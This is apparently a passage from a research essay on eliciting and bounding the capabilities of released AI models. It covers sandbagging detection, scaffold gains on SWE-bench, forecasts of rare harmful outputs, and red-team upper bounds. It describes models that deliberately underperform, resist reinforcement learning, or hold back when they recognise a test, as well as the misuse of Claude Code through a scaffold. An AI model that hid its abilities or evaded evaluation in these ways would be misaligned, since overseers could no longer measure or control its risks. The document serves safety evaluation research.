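In a thought experiment, a judge gives a model 20 worked solutions to a problem and asks it to send back something that matches each one. The final answers run from 0 to 9, and each appears once with valid reasoning and once with flawed reasoning. The judge reads only the final answers. A model that misreads 8 as 3 must respond to 8s and 3s in the same way, so it will get one of them wrong and the judge will notice. But a model that also understands the reasoning can give exactly the same responses as one that reads only the answers, so the judge can't tell them apart. Passing the test therefore shows that the model perceives at least as much as the judge,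 but not how much more.

Mahran also proves that if a stronger model exactly reproduces a weaker model's behaviour, no behavioural test can distinguish them. He concludes that a safety argument based only on behavioural tests must assume the model is cooperating. Barnett and Thiergart reached a similar conclusion about upper bounds on capability, reasoning that testers may not have tried hard enough, but by Mahran's argument the problem would remain however hard they tried.

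The result concerns the differences a model can perceive, which are necessary but not sufficient for an ability. It shows only that exact imitation is possible in principle, not that any real model could or would do it. It doesn't cover fine-tuning or weight noise, because they produce a different model. A new prompt is another input to the same model, so if one recovers a hidden ability, the imitation wasn't exact.

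In practice, a model that behaved like a weaker one on every possible input would be no more dangerous than the weaker one until somebody changed its weights, which anyone can do with an open-weight model. A model that matches the weaker one in tests but not elsewhere is more worrying. Some input would expose the difference, but the testers may not know how to find it.

### Training on tasks that testers can check

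If behaviour alone isn't enough, testers can try training the model to succeed. *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis*, a 2023 essay, proposes that, with rare exceptions, people can use existing training methods to get a model to do any task it is capable of, as long as they can check whether it has done it. The hypothesis excludes wildly superhuman models. The essay's example is a computer that displays a blue banana only if someone has hacked it. The tester can tell whether the model succeeded by looking for the banana, without knowing how to hack the computer.

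The main argument in favour is that the model already has the knowledge, so training only has to bring it out. In an interview quoted in the essay, Dwarkesh Patel asks the researcher Carl Shulman about a communist spy in the Manhattan Project who could keep delivering research while passing on secrets. Shulman rejects the comparison because nobody was adjusting the spy's brain after every piece of work to make him more helpful.

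The main argument against the stronger hypothesis is that training has nothing to reward if the tester can't demonstrate the hack and the model never performs it. The essay therefore also considers a weaker hypothesis, limited to tasks people can already do themselves, and leaves the stronger one open.

Experiments since then support the weaker version better than the stronger one. Single demonstrations recovered a great deal of the locked model's ability, while reinforcement learning struggled when the model rarely succeeded. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) also found in *Exploration Hacking* that models trained to resist reinforcement learning could resist it on some biosecurity and AI research tasks. The two versions differ on tasks such as writing a working browser exploit, which is easy to check but very hard to demonstrate.

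*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* found that a supervisor weaker than the model could reliably restore the performance the model was holding back in mathematics, science and programming, by combining fine-tuning on demonstrations with reinforcement learning. A summary from the research programme MATS adds that neither method was reliable alone, and that success depended on the model being unable to tell training from later use. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* notes that the tasks were short and single-step, unlike a long programming or research project.

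The hypothesis also depends on what "can do a task" means. If it means that a little fine-tuning would get the model to do the task, the hypothesis is close to true by definition. If it allows any amount of training, testers might teach the model something it couldn't do before. One compromise is to count a model as capable if training on 1,000 good demonstrations would be enough, even if nobody has them, and then test whether people without those demonstrations can get the same result with a much larger budget.

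But each ability may need its own attempt. If testers use 1% of the original training compute on each of 1,000 abilities, they will use ten times as much compute as the original training did. They could avoid this if training against underperformance on a few tasks removed it everywhere. Greenblatt and colleagues found some support for this, since demonstrations in one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. In Taylor and colleagues' game, training on one test also usually helped the model that underperformed broadly, but it did almost nothing for the model that underperformed only on hacking puzzles. The auditors ran out of time before they could train that model on the hacking puzzles, and they classified it as honest.

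## Records of what others do with released models

An audit ends after a set number of hours, but people can keep working with a released model for years. The standard view assumes that the model's capability stays the same during that time, and its defenders can attribute any later rise in scores to better measurement. But the rise still matters to anyone who judged the model safe on the earlier score. Public records give some idea of how large such rises can be.

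### One version of GPT-4 on SWE-bench

SWE-bench is a set of 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests, called issues, from 12 open-source Python projects. A system receives an issue and the project's code and has to write a change that passes hidden tests. SWE-bench Lite is an easier subset of 300 of these issues.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a later one called CodeR. OpenAI released several versions of GPT-4, so some of that range could have come from the model. But Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, re-examined leaderboard entries that include three for a single version, from November 2023:

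| Scaffold | Issues solved | Score | Score with stricter tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 8 | 2.67% | 2.33% |
| SWE-agent | 54 | 18.00% | 17.33% |
| CodeR | 85 | 28.33% | 26.67% |

With retrieval, a program picks out files that resemble the issue, and the model writes its change without running any code. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) instead gave the model commands designed for it, so that it could look through the project, edit files and run tests. This raised the score on the full SWE-bench from about 1.7% to 12.5%, according to *The End of Code Review* (2026).

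*CodeR* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) divided bug fixing among five agents. A manager chooses a plan, and the others reproduce the bug, locate it, edit the code and check the result. Ten of their commands came from SWE-agent and seven from another scaffold, AutoCodeRover, so outsiders were building on one another's work.

Part of CodeR is ordinary debugging software. It ranks the functions most likely to contain the bug by combining the wording of the issue with a record of which lines run when a test fails. On 104 issues, it ranked a correct function first 12% of the time using the wording alone, 7% using the test record alone, and 16% using both.

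Yu and colleagues wrote stricter tests because some changes had passed without fixing the issue. They also repaired the program that reads the test results. These corrections removed only five of CodeR's 85 successes. Luck also explains little of the rise, which was almost 26 points. If 20 equally good scaffolds each had a true success rate of 28%, and their errors were independent, the best score on 300 issues would on average be about five points above that rate.

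Fine-tuning contributed nothing, since the version of the model stayed the same. The effect of the scaffold is much harder to separate from the effect of inference compute. An agent that searches, edits and tests repeatedly uses far more tokens than a model that writes one change, and the leaderboard doesn't show how well simple retrieval would have done with the same number of tokens.

Sometimes a model's score rises because the test has improved. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 SWE-bench issues and discarded 68.3% of them because of vague descriptions, unfair tests or other problems. It made SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues, from the rest. With the best open-source scaffold, GPT-4o scored 16% on the original test and 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among issues of similar difficulty, so the increase did not come only from removing hard ones.

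### Unpublished failures and leaked answers

Researchers mostly publish the scaffolds that work, so leaderboards are a poor guide to what a typical attempt at improvement achieves. They are more useful for estimating what a determined attacker could achieve, since the attacker can copy the best published attempt.

People also lose interest in old models. GPT-4's recorded score on SWE-bench Lite stopped rising in June 2024, at 28.3%, and by August the best system had reached 43%. Few researchers would spend months building a sixth agent for GPT-4 when they could switch to a better model. When a model's recorded scores stop rising, it may have reached its limit, or people may only have stopped working with it.

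Leaks are a problem mainly for comparisons between models. SWE-bench uses public code, which developers also use for training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about the test. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some issues. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 issues that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the issue didn't mention but that GPT-5.2 remembered from the software's release notes.

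This makes it harder to say how much of the later progress came from better models. The best scores on SWE-bench Verified passed 50% by late 2024 and 70% by late 2025, but those systems combined new models with new scaffolds, and the newer models may have been trained on more of the answers. Leaks can't explain the rise in the fixed GPT-4 version's score in the same way, because it had no further training between the retrieval test and CodeR. At most, a better scaffold may have helped it reproduce a fix that was already in its training data.

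OpenAI also examined 138 issues that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. These flawed issues make up about 16% of the whole test, so it isn't surprising that progress slowed as the best score approached 81%.

### Measuring the gains in training compute

A ten-point gain in mathematics and a ten-point gain in coding may not be equally impressive. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made the first systematic attempt to put such gains into a common unit. They asked how much more training compute a developer would need to get the same improvement without the technique. If *C* is the compute used to train the model, and *C*′ is the compute that would produce the improved score without the technique, then

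compute-equivalent gain = *C*′/*C*.

If a technique adds 8 points to a model's mathematics score, and training with 200 times as much compute adds 20, the technique is equivalent to about 8 times as much training compute (200<sup>8/20</sup>), assuming the score rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. Davidson and colleagues calculated the gain this way for a technique in which a second model learns to check each step of a solution. More often they could give only a minimum. For example, a model with 6 billion parameters and a verifier that chose among 100 answers beat a model with 175 billion parameters and no verifier. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26-fold.

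Here are some of their estimates:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Training to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on some benchmarks, none in translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| An agent that searches among possible actions (LATS) | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | 80 times |
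| A verifier that chooses among 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training on a larger model's explanations (Orca) | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the surveyed techniques had a gain above 5, and the extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so far more people can afford to improve a model than to train one.

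The individual numbers are much less reliable than the general pattern. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their data from the papers that introduced the techniques, which may have used benchmarks that favoured them. The gain can also be large because extra training barely raises a particular score. A technique that adds 10 points has a gain of 10 if tenfold compute also adds 10 points, but a gain of 100,000 if tenfold compute adds only 2. This kind of calculation gave a gain of 1.2 million for one set of mathematics problems, and Davidson and colleagues say some of these estimates seem implausibly high.

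We also can't multiply the gains together. DeepMind researchers added six techniques, one after another, to AlphaCode, a system for programming contests. Its success rate rose from 6.7% to 12.2% overall, but three of the six steps lowered it slightly. Davidson and colleagues estimate the combined gain at about 6.

Later work has not produced a better general measure. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* concludes that the existing data are insufficient for good forecasts, criticises the compute-equivalent measure and recommends experiments on dangerous capabilities themselves. The estimate from Metaculus's tournaments is expressed in time instead of compute. It values good scaffolding at about nine months of progress, but covers only forecasting.

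*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute can replace about a tenfold increase in training compute. In the paper's own example, a model trained with a tenth of the compute of a larger one needed about 14 times as many tokens to match it on difficult science questions (1.6 million instead of 111,300). Beyond a certain point, more inference compute brings no further improvement.

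### What people do with published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can change the model itself. If the weights stay private, outsiders can change only what surrounds the model, apart from any fine-tuning the developer offers.

Several techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed started from another group's published model. Toolformer began as GPT-J, an open-weight model with about 6 billion parameters. Researchers trained it to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. In another project, researchers had the GPT-Neo models write programming puzzles and solutions, ran the solutions to find the correct ones, and trained the models on those. This used about 0.04% of the original training compute and improved the smallest model more than switching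 to one 22 times its size.

Orca's makers built it by training a LLaMA model of 13 billion parameters on detailed explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They didn't need the GPT models' weights to do this. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT in a broad range of subjects. This method, often called distillation, needs a stronger model to learn from, so it can bring a small model closer to the frontier but can't improve the best model.

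People also merge models, for example by averaging the weights of two fine-tuned versions of the same original. This takes very little computation, and the merged model may behave differently from both versions.

A company can also build a product on another firm's model without having the weights, by sending requests over the internet and putting its own software around the answers. *Position*, the paper on non-model gains, points out that most such products don't significantly extend what AI can do. But some do, and some users build such systems for harmful purposes. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to misuse it.

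Small open-weight models can also gain a great deal from inference compute. *Position* cites a method that repeatedly combines a model's own attempts at a problem. With this method, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model performed about as well as o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI.

Unlike oil, model weights are not used up, so a thousand people can use the same weights without leaving less for anyone else. Fine-tuning a copy leaves the original intact, and training Orca on GPT-4's explanations did not change GPT-4. New techniques also spread to people who downloaded the weights years earlier.

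Methods for open populations allow for arrivals and departures, but they still count separate animals. A fine-tuned model inherits most of its parent's abilities, may gain new ones, and may lose some, since training on new tasks can reduce skill at old ones. Adding up the abilities of all the descendants would count the same ones thousands of times. It is more useful to ask what the best available descendant can do. That level can rise even if most descendants are worse than the original, and it will rarely fall, because nobody can recall published weights.

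### Responsibility for the whole system

If outsiders supply much of what a system can do, testing the model alone misses their contribution. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments and buyers should therefore assess whole systems as well as models, especially for their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

They tested a very small model, with 1.2 billion parameters, on a short program with nine planted security flaws. When they combined the model with conventional bug-finding software and handmade test inputs, the system found all nine. The model alone couldn't trigger any of the flaws, though it did point to two of the faulty lines.

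Crediting the model with all nine would be a serious mistake, because they were almost entirely due to the scaffold. A single score for a whole system can overstate what the model contributes, and a score from a poor scaffold can understate what the model could do in a better one. Riegler and colleagues want evaluators to report the model's contribution separately.

Their experiment is only a case study. They had repeatedly improved the scaffold against the same nine flaws, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would do on other software. They also didn't try a larger model, which might have found the flaws without help. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether systems matter more than models.

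They argue that the legal duty to assess a system should fall on whoever controls it and can foresee what it will do, which is often the person who builds the harness. The European Union's AI Act assigns duties to providers, deployers, distributors and importers, and a harness builder may not clearly be any of these. Under European Commission guidance, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. A harness uses no training compute, and fine-tuning would usually fall far below the limit, since the most compute-intensive example in Davidson and colleagues' table of techniques used about 10%.

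Riegler and colleagues say the model's developer should still publish its test results as lower bounds and state how it obtained them. If it plans to publish the weights, it should do its elicitation work first, because it will have no control afterwards.

Riegler and colleagues intend the duty to assess harnesses to fall on evaluators, buyers and companies that report or rely on capability figures. They agree that criminals won't assess their own. They also accept that restricting access to a model can be sensible because its developer can't tell what others will get it to do.

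Another objection is that good harnesses take expertise, so restricting the best models still stops most attackers. One reply is that the states and organised criminals whom policymakers worry about most already have the expertise. That seems right, but keeping ordinary criminals away from the best models would still be valuable. That benefit will shrink as people publish better harnesses. Regulators would also struggle to find the few companies whose software makes a dangerous difference among the thousands that build products on AI models.

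### How much recent models could still do

A released model's capability overhang is the capability it could show under better use but hasn't yet shown. Researchers disagree about how large the overhang is.

Some hold that nobody has fully elicited the capabilities of any recent model. On this view, the last models that researchers explored thoroughly were probably ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015, and BERT, a language model from 2018, because thousands of people spent years adapting them to different tasks. Developers now replace their leading models within months, and they usually gain more by training the next model than by finding better ways to use the last one. Reasoning models became public only in late 2024, so there may be other large improvements that nobody has thought of.

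A bold version of this view is that a strong team, given four years and a tenth of the original pretraining compute, could get today's best models to do 95% of current AI research tasks. Most people would probably doubt this, but it is hard to see how anyone could disprove it without trying. This difficulty is a good reason not to treat current scores as a ceiling, but it isn't evidence that the claim is true.

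Others think failures mostly reflect the model's own limits. They see models struggle with difficult bugs or unfamiliar code in ways that look like poor understanding, which a scaffold can only partly repair. A long prompt written for one task may also contain much of the human thinking the task requires. Developers now use reinforcement learning on a large scale, which may already bring out most of the capability that is easy to reach. If the overhang were very large, they argue, people should be able to get the best models of 18 months ago to perform as well as today's.

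Records from coding support both views to some extent. GPT-4 solved about ten times as many issues with CodeR as with retrieval, so its early scores badly understated what people could do with it. But CodeR, which uses five agents and a set of debugging tools, still got it to only 28% on SWE-bench Lite. In July 2025, the SWE-bench team announced that a 100-line scaffold had reached 65% on SWE-bench Verified with a newer model. The tests differ, and the newer model may have seen some of the answers, but leaks and an easier test are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

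The 100-line scaffold also came within about ten points of the best SWE-bench Verified score from around August 2025, which OpenAI puts at 74.9%. Elaborate scaffolds may therefore add less to newer models on short coding tasks, which developers have trained them heavily to do. Davidson and colleagues likewise found smaller gains from step-by-step prompting in the more recent models they checked.

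This doesn't seem to be true of every task. Epoch AI still says that the scaffold matters as much to a SWE-bench Verified score as the model's own ability. Riegler and colleagues describe a 2026 study, AgentFlow, in which publicly ranked harnesses for the same model scored from 20% to 80% on 89 command-line tasks. The AgentFlow researchers then had a program search for better harnesses around an open-weight model. After seven days on 192 graphics processors, the system had found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser. Its maker confirmed all ten, including two critical ones that could let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox. Finding such flaws is easier than building a complete attack, but few people would have expected these discoveries from the model's ordinary test scores.

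One way to estimate the overhang is to assume that a model could do as well on messy, neglected tasks as it does on those its developer trained it for. This assumption gives a reasonable rough limit when the tasks are similar. It is less useful for tasks where a model might do better than any person, because nobody knows what to compare those tasks with.

Part of the disagreement is about cost. Some people who think the overhang is small leave out gains that take enormous amounts of inference compute, because using that much is so inefficient. That makes sense for a company choosing between an old model and a new one, but an intelligence agency that needs a single working browser exploit may be happy to pay for the compute.

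## Forecasting what an existing model can be made to do

An attacker willing to buy a lot of compute needs to know how much will be enough, and so does a developer who wants to rule out the attack. Both can experiment on the model because it already exists. But nobody can try every prompt, budget and scaffold that people will use over the next year, so testers have to extrapolate from the ones they have tried.

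### Extending a compute curve

The simplest forecast extends a curve of the model's score against its budget. Testers let the model run for a long time and record how many tokens it has used when it first succeeds. The score at any smaller budget is the share of runs that had succeeded by then, so one set of long runs gives the whole curve. If the score rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in budget, then

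*s*(*B*) = *s*<sub>0</sub> + *g* log<sub>10</sub>(*B*/*B*<sub>0</sub>),

where *s*<sub>0</sub> is the score at a budget of *B*<sub>0</sub> tokens and *g* is the gain in points per tenfold increase. To reach a threshold *θ*, the budget has to grow by a factor of 10<sup>(*θ* − *s*<sub>0</sub>)/*g*</sup>.

Suppose a model scores 40% with one million tokens, and its developer considers a score of 60% dangerous. On FrontierMath, McFadyen and colleagues found an average gain of 11.7 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, another 20 points take 20/11.7, or about 1.7, tenfold increases, so the model would need about 50 million tokens. But the study reports a spread of 11.0 points around the average. If this is a standard deviation, a slope one standard deviation higher or lower gives a completely different answer:

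| Gain per tenfold increase | Increase in tokens needed to go from 40% to 60% |
|---|---|
| 0.7 points | More than 10<sup>28</sup> times |
| 11.7 points | About 50 times |
| 22.7 points | About 8 times |

A tester can narrow this range by using the slope of the particular model instead of an average over several, but the forecast still depends on the shape of the curve. A straight line eventually passes 100%, which is impossible, so a forecaster might prefer an S-shaped curve that flattens as it approaches 100%. Both may fit the data up to 40% equally well. If they have the same slope at 40%, their forecasts for reaching 60% are close, at 51 times the tokens for the straight line and 46 times for the S-shaped curve. For reaching 90%, the straight line predicts 19,000 times the tokens and the S-shaped curve about 220,000.

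A smooth average can also hide sudden changes on single tasks. If ten tasks each become solvable at a different budget, the average rises in small steps, even though the model goes from never solving each task to always solving it. A developer worried about one task, such as building a browser exploit, can't tell from the average what budget the model would need to do it.

### Why a flat curve may come from the test

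A curve may stop rising because the model has reached its limit, but a cap on the number of steps, a timeout or poor handling of a long history can also flatten it. McFadyen and colleagues' software also stopped runs in which the model kept repeating an answer. In runs without feedback, this rule ended 94% of attempts on FrontierMath and every attempt on HealthBench, while on TerminalBench about a third of attempts used up all their tokens.

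Although the limit on HealthBench was 10 million tokens, no run without feedback reached it. Raising the limit to 100 million would have changed nothing unless the testers also changed the stopping rule. The models may have been unable to do better, since the software prompted them to try a different approach each time. But we can't infer from a flat curve under this rule what would happen if, for example, a better scaffold forced the model to start again from a different idea.

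The best way to divide the budget also changes with its size. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short runs did better than one long run once the total budget reached about 219,000 tokens. On FrontierMath this happened only at 9 to 10 million tokens. A curve based on single long runs may therefore understate what someone could get from the model with the same budget. A cautious forecaster would also plot curves for several shorter runs and use the highest curve at each budget.

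Compute curves relax part of the stock picture's first assumption by showing capability as a function of compute. But the prompt and scaffold are still fixed, and forecasting from the curves still requires assuming that nobody adds other tools or models, that the model is trying, and that the set-up doesn't improve after the test. A curve drawn with Astra's worse harness wouldn't show the 36-point gain from the better one.

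Few people have tested how well this method forecasts. In their main analysis, McFadyen and colleagues describe the curves but don't check whether results at small budgets predict results at larger ones. Testers could easily check this by fitting a line to scores up to one million tokens and comparing it with the scores they already have at ten million. Until more people do this, a compute curve seems reasonable for predicting the effect of a few times more compute in the same scaffold. Beyond about a hundredfold, the choice of curve probably affects the forecast more than the data do.

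### Estimating the worst case from a small sample

A model may do something dangerous only with unusual prompts or on rare attempts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it gave one answer to each, always choosing the most likely next token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

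Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to forecast what will happen with many more prompts. Counting successes doesn't distinguish a prompt that works once in a thousand attempts from one that never works, if both fail in the test. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the probability *p* that each prompt produces the behaviour, and convert it into a score:

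*ψ* = −log(−log *p*).

This stretches out the probabilities near 0 and 1, so that the highest scores tend to follow a simple pattern. Let *S*(*ψ*) be the share of prompts that score above *ψ*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for a common type of distribution the logarithm of this share falls roughly in a straight line:

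log *S*(*ψ*) ≈ *aψ* + *b*,

where *a* is negative. Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the sample. To find the score that one prompt in *n* exceeds, they set *S* to 1/*n*, which gives

*Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.

Reversing the first formula turns this score back into a probability, *p* = exp(−exp(−*Q*(*n*))).

For example, suppose that in a sample of 1,000 prompts, about one in 100 scores above −2 and the best scores about −1. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then adds 1 to the highest score:

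| Number of prompts | Highest score expected | Chance that the best prompt works | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2 | 0.06% | Sample |
| 1,000 | −1 | 6.6% | Sample |
| 10,000 | 0 | 37% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 | 69% | Forecast |

No prompt in the sample works more than about 7% of the time, but the forecast is that someone who tries 100,000 prompts will find one that usually works. This forecast is much more informative than the upper bound from a run of failures, which doesn't show how close the model came to succeeding.

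Jones and colleagues tested their method on Claude models from 2024. A version of Claude without refusal training wrote requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they predicted the highest probability that any single request would elicit the instructions in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 requests to predict the result for 90,000.

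The average error, however, was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% figure covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Underestimates are worse for safety than overestimates, and the simpler method produced them 72% of the time, compared with 34% for Jones and colleagues' method.

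Most of these tests measured how likely the model was to write one particular harmful sentence, which can be calculated without sampling. This measure misses other wordings of the same information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. The forecasting method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the most effective request would work on more than half of attempts.

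### Where the worst-case estimates fail

The method works only if the highest scores stay on the line far beyond the sample and the sample contains the kinds of prompt that will prove most dangerous. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses an unusual trick that works very well. A sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no such prompt, while 100,000 later prompts will contain about ten. If the sample contains none, the line describes only ordinary prompts and the forecast will be too low. Unseen-species estimates have the same weakness.

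This seems to happen with real users. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to chatbot prompts marked as toxic and forecast the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for the next 2,050. They chose this example to show a large error, but an error that large over an eightfold increase in prompts is still worrying.

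Schwarzer and Niekum made forecasts more accurate by changing the model. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small sample and a large one, used the small sample to forecast the highest scores in the large one, and fine-tuned the model to reduce the error. In a game in which the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. A version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced it by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts and improved the forecast for 33 of the 40 held-out sets of prompts. The approach could help a developer who wants its own service to fail predictably. But the improved forecast applies to the fine-tuned model, not the original, and as Schwarzer and Niekum point out, a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer.

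Angell and colleagues address another problem, which is that estimating very small probabilities takes many samples. They make an unsafe version of the model by altering its activations, sample answers from that version, and correct for the change. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time, each appearance of that answer in the unsafe version's samples counts as a thousandth of a success. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, for which ordinary sampling needs 10 to 20 times as many samples. The technique requires access to the model's weights.

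They then used estimates from 30% of their requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This test is much easier than Jones and colleagues' because the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first. The data also consisted of 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, so a random split would almost always put versions of the same request in both sets. But rewording a request, even without trying to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

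An attacker would go further by studying each failure and writing a better prompt. Jones and colleagues simulated attackers who don't adapt this way, and they acknowledge that real ones may. The method also scores each prompt separately, so it misses an attacker who combines harmless-looking answers to several questions. It also fails on a model that recognises the test and holds back, because all the measured probabilities will be too low. I'd trust the method, though it allows capability to vary only with the prompt and otherwise needs the stock picture's assumptions about combination, reaction to measurement and change over time.

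But this holds only for a developer's own service, where next month's prompts will probably resemble last month's, not for an attacker searching for the best prompt.

### A red team in place of the attacker

A developer can avoid much of this extrapolation by hiring people to attack the model. Elicitation normally gives only a lower bound on what a model can be made to do, but Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out when it can also give an upper bound. The developer chooses a measure of harm and a test task that resembles it, then replaces the people it is worried about with a red team that is at least as capable.

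Let *A* be the conditions that a particular attacker can reach during a stated period, and *T* the conditions that the red team tries. If the red team can do everything the attacker can, then

max *p*(*m*, *c*) over *A* ≤ max *p*(*m*, *c*) over *T*.

This reverses the inequality for outsiders in general. The red team only has to match the attacker named in the claim, not everyone in the world.

Redwood Research gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors representing lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber all such terrorists and are probably more skilled. Better-organised attackers are harder to represent, because ten skilled hackers working for a year put in 520 person-weeks, while 100 contractors working for four weeks put in 400. The red team also has to represent all the attackers together, because if 1,000 separate groups each have a 0.1% chance of success,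 the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

The argument assumes a stationary deployment, in which the model and its environment stay fixed. Real conditions change, but a developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can treat a long deployment as a series of short stationary ones. When somebody publishes a better scaffold, the red team can repeat the test with it. If the model then proves too dangerous, the developer can restrict access.

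This arrangement fails if the weights are published or stolen, because outsiders can then keep improving the model for as long as they like. Redwood Research doubts that any developer could find a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community". The developer can test the model again next year, but it can't withdraw the copies if the result is bad. Before publishing the weights, it would have to predict how much everyone's methods will improve, or accept that its bound covers only a short period.

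The red team also has to get the model's full effort. Redwood Research treats this as a separate problem and suggests looking for evidence that the model isn't sandbagging, such as an inability to come up with that strategy, scores that fit the trend from earlier models, and the expected drop in performance on harder problems. If such evidence isn't enough, the developer can fine-tune the model on some dangerous tasks and test it on others. But if the developer trains it on five of ten tasks, the model may be sandbagging only on one of the other five.

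Fine-tuning on human demonstrations can hide ability, because a model's best way of working may differ from a person's. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did, so training an agent to imitate the experts might make it perform worse.

This method depends least on the first of the four assumptions, since the red team can vary the prompt, the tools and the budget together. It can also test combinations directly. It still depends on the model's cooperation and on conditions staying fixed until the next test. The method has no real forecasting record, because Redwood Research has offered an argument for it but no experiment. Developers could create a record by publishing their red teams' best results and comparing them with what outsiders achieve later. The argument is convincing when the model is on a secure server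 and the attacker has modest capabilities, but it gives little reassurance about published weights beyond the first few months.

### Safety margins and rules for testing again

A safety margin is the gap a developer leaves between the score it measures and the score it considers dangerous. Stelling and colleagues recommend including one in every threshold, because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. For an existing model, the margin has to cover everything people will learn before the next test about how to use the model.

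The model that scores 40% against a threshold of 60% has a margin of 20 points. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 11.7 points, that margin covers about 50 times as much compute. If a new scaffold adds 10 points, the remaining margin covers only about 7 times as much. Better scaffolds raised GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite by almost 26 points, which would have exceeded the whole margin with the same compute budget. Points on different tests aren't equivalent, but the example suggests that a margin of a few points is probably too small for tasks that depend heavily on the scaffold.

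*Position*, the paper on non-model gains, warns that developers can't yet rely heavily on forecasts of such gains when making safety decisions. It recommends measuring how much existing techniques add to a base model, so that developers have some basis for setting the safety margin.

Rules for margins and repeated tests come mainly from developers' own policies, and governments increasingly refer to those policies. A company can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing the Act's Code of Practice. The Code requires companies to give the EU's AI Office a safety policy that meets certain criteria and to monitor their models after release.

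The policies often leave the important decisions open. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and without a defined level of acceptable risk nobody can calculate whether a margin is large enough. In many policies, the company "may consider" an action or will take it "as appropriate". Some commitments became weaker in later versions without a clear explanation. The scores measure only what companies wrote down, and a company may test more carefully than its policy requires.

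A rule can set a fixed trigger for new tests, such as every three months or after a fourfold increase in training compute. Outsiders can easily check these triggers, but one based on training compute is nearly useless for an existing model, because a better scaffold would never set it off. A calendar works better, although a major new technique might appear the day after a test. *Position* suggests retesting a released model whenever important new techniques appear. That fits the problem more closely, but it gives the developer more freedom to decide that a technique isn't important. A sensible rule would set a latest date for the next test and list events that require an earlier one.

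### Putting an expiry date on a capability claim

A developer can estimate that latest date from the margin. Let *θ* be the dangerous score, *s* the measured score and *h* an allowance for better scaffolds. As before, *g* is the gain per tenfold increase in compute, and *r* is the number of tenfold increases per year in the compute that the attacker can afford. The margin then lasts for

(*θ* − *s* − *h*)/(*g* × *r*) years.

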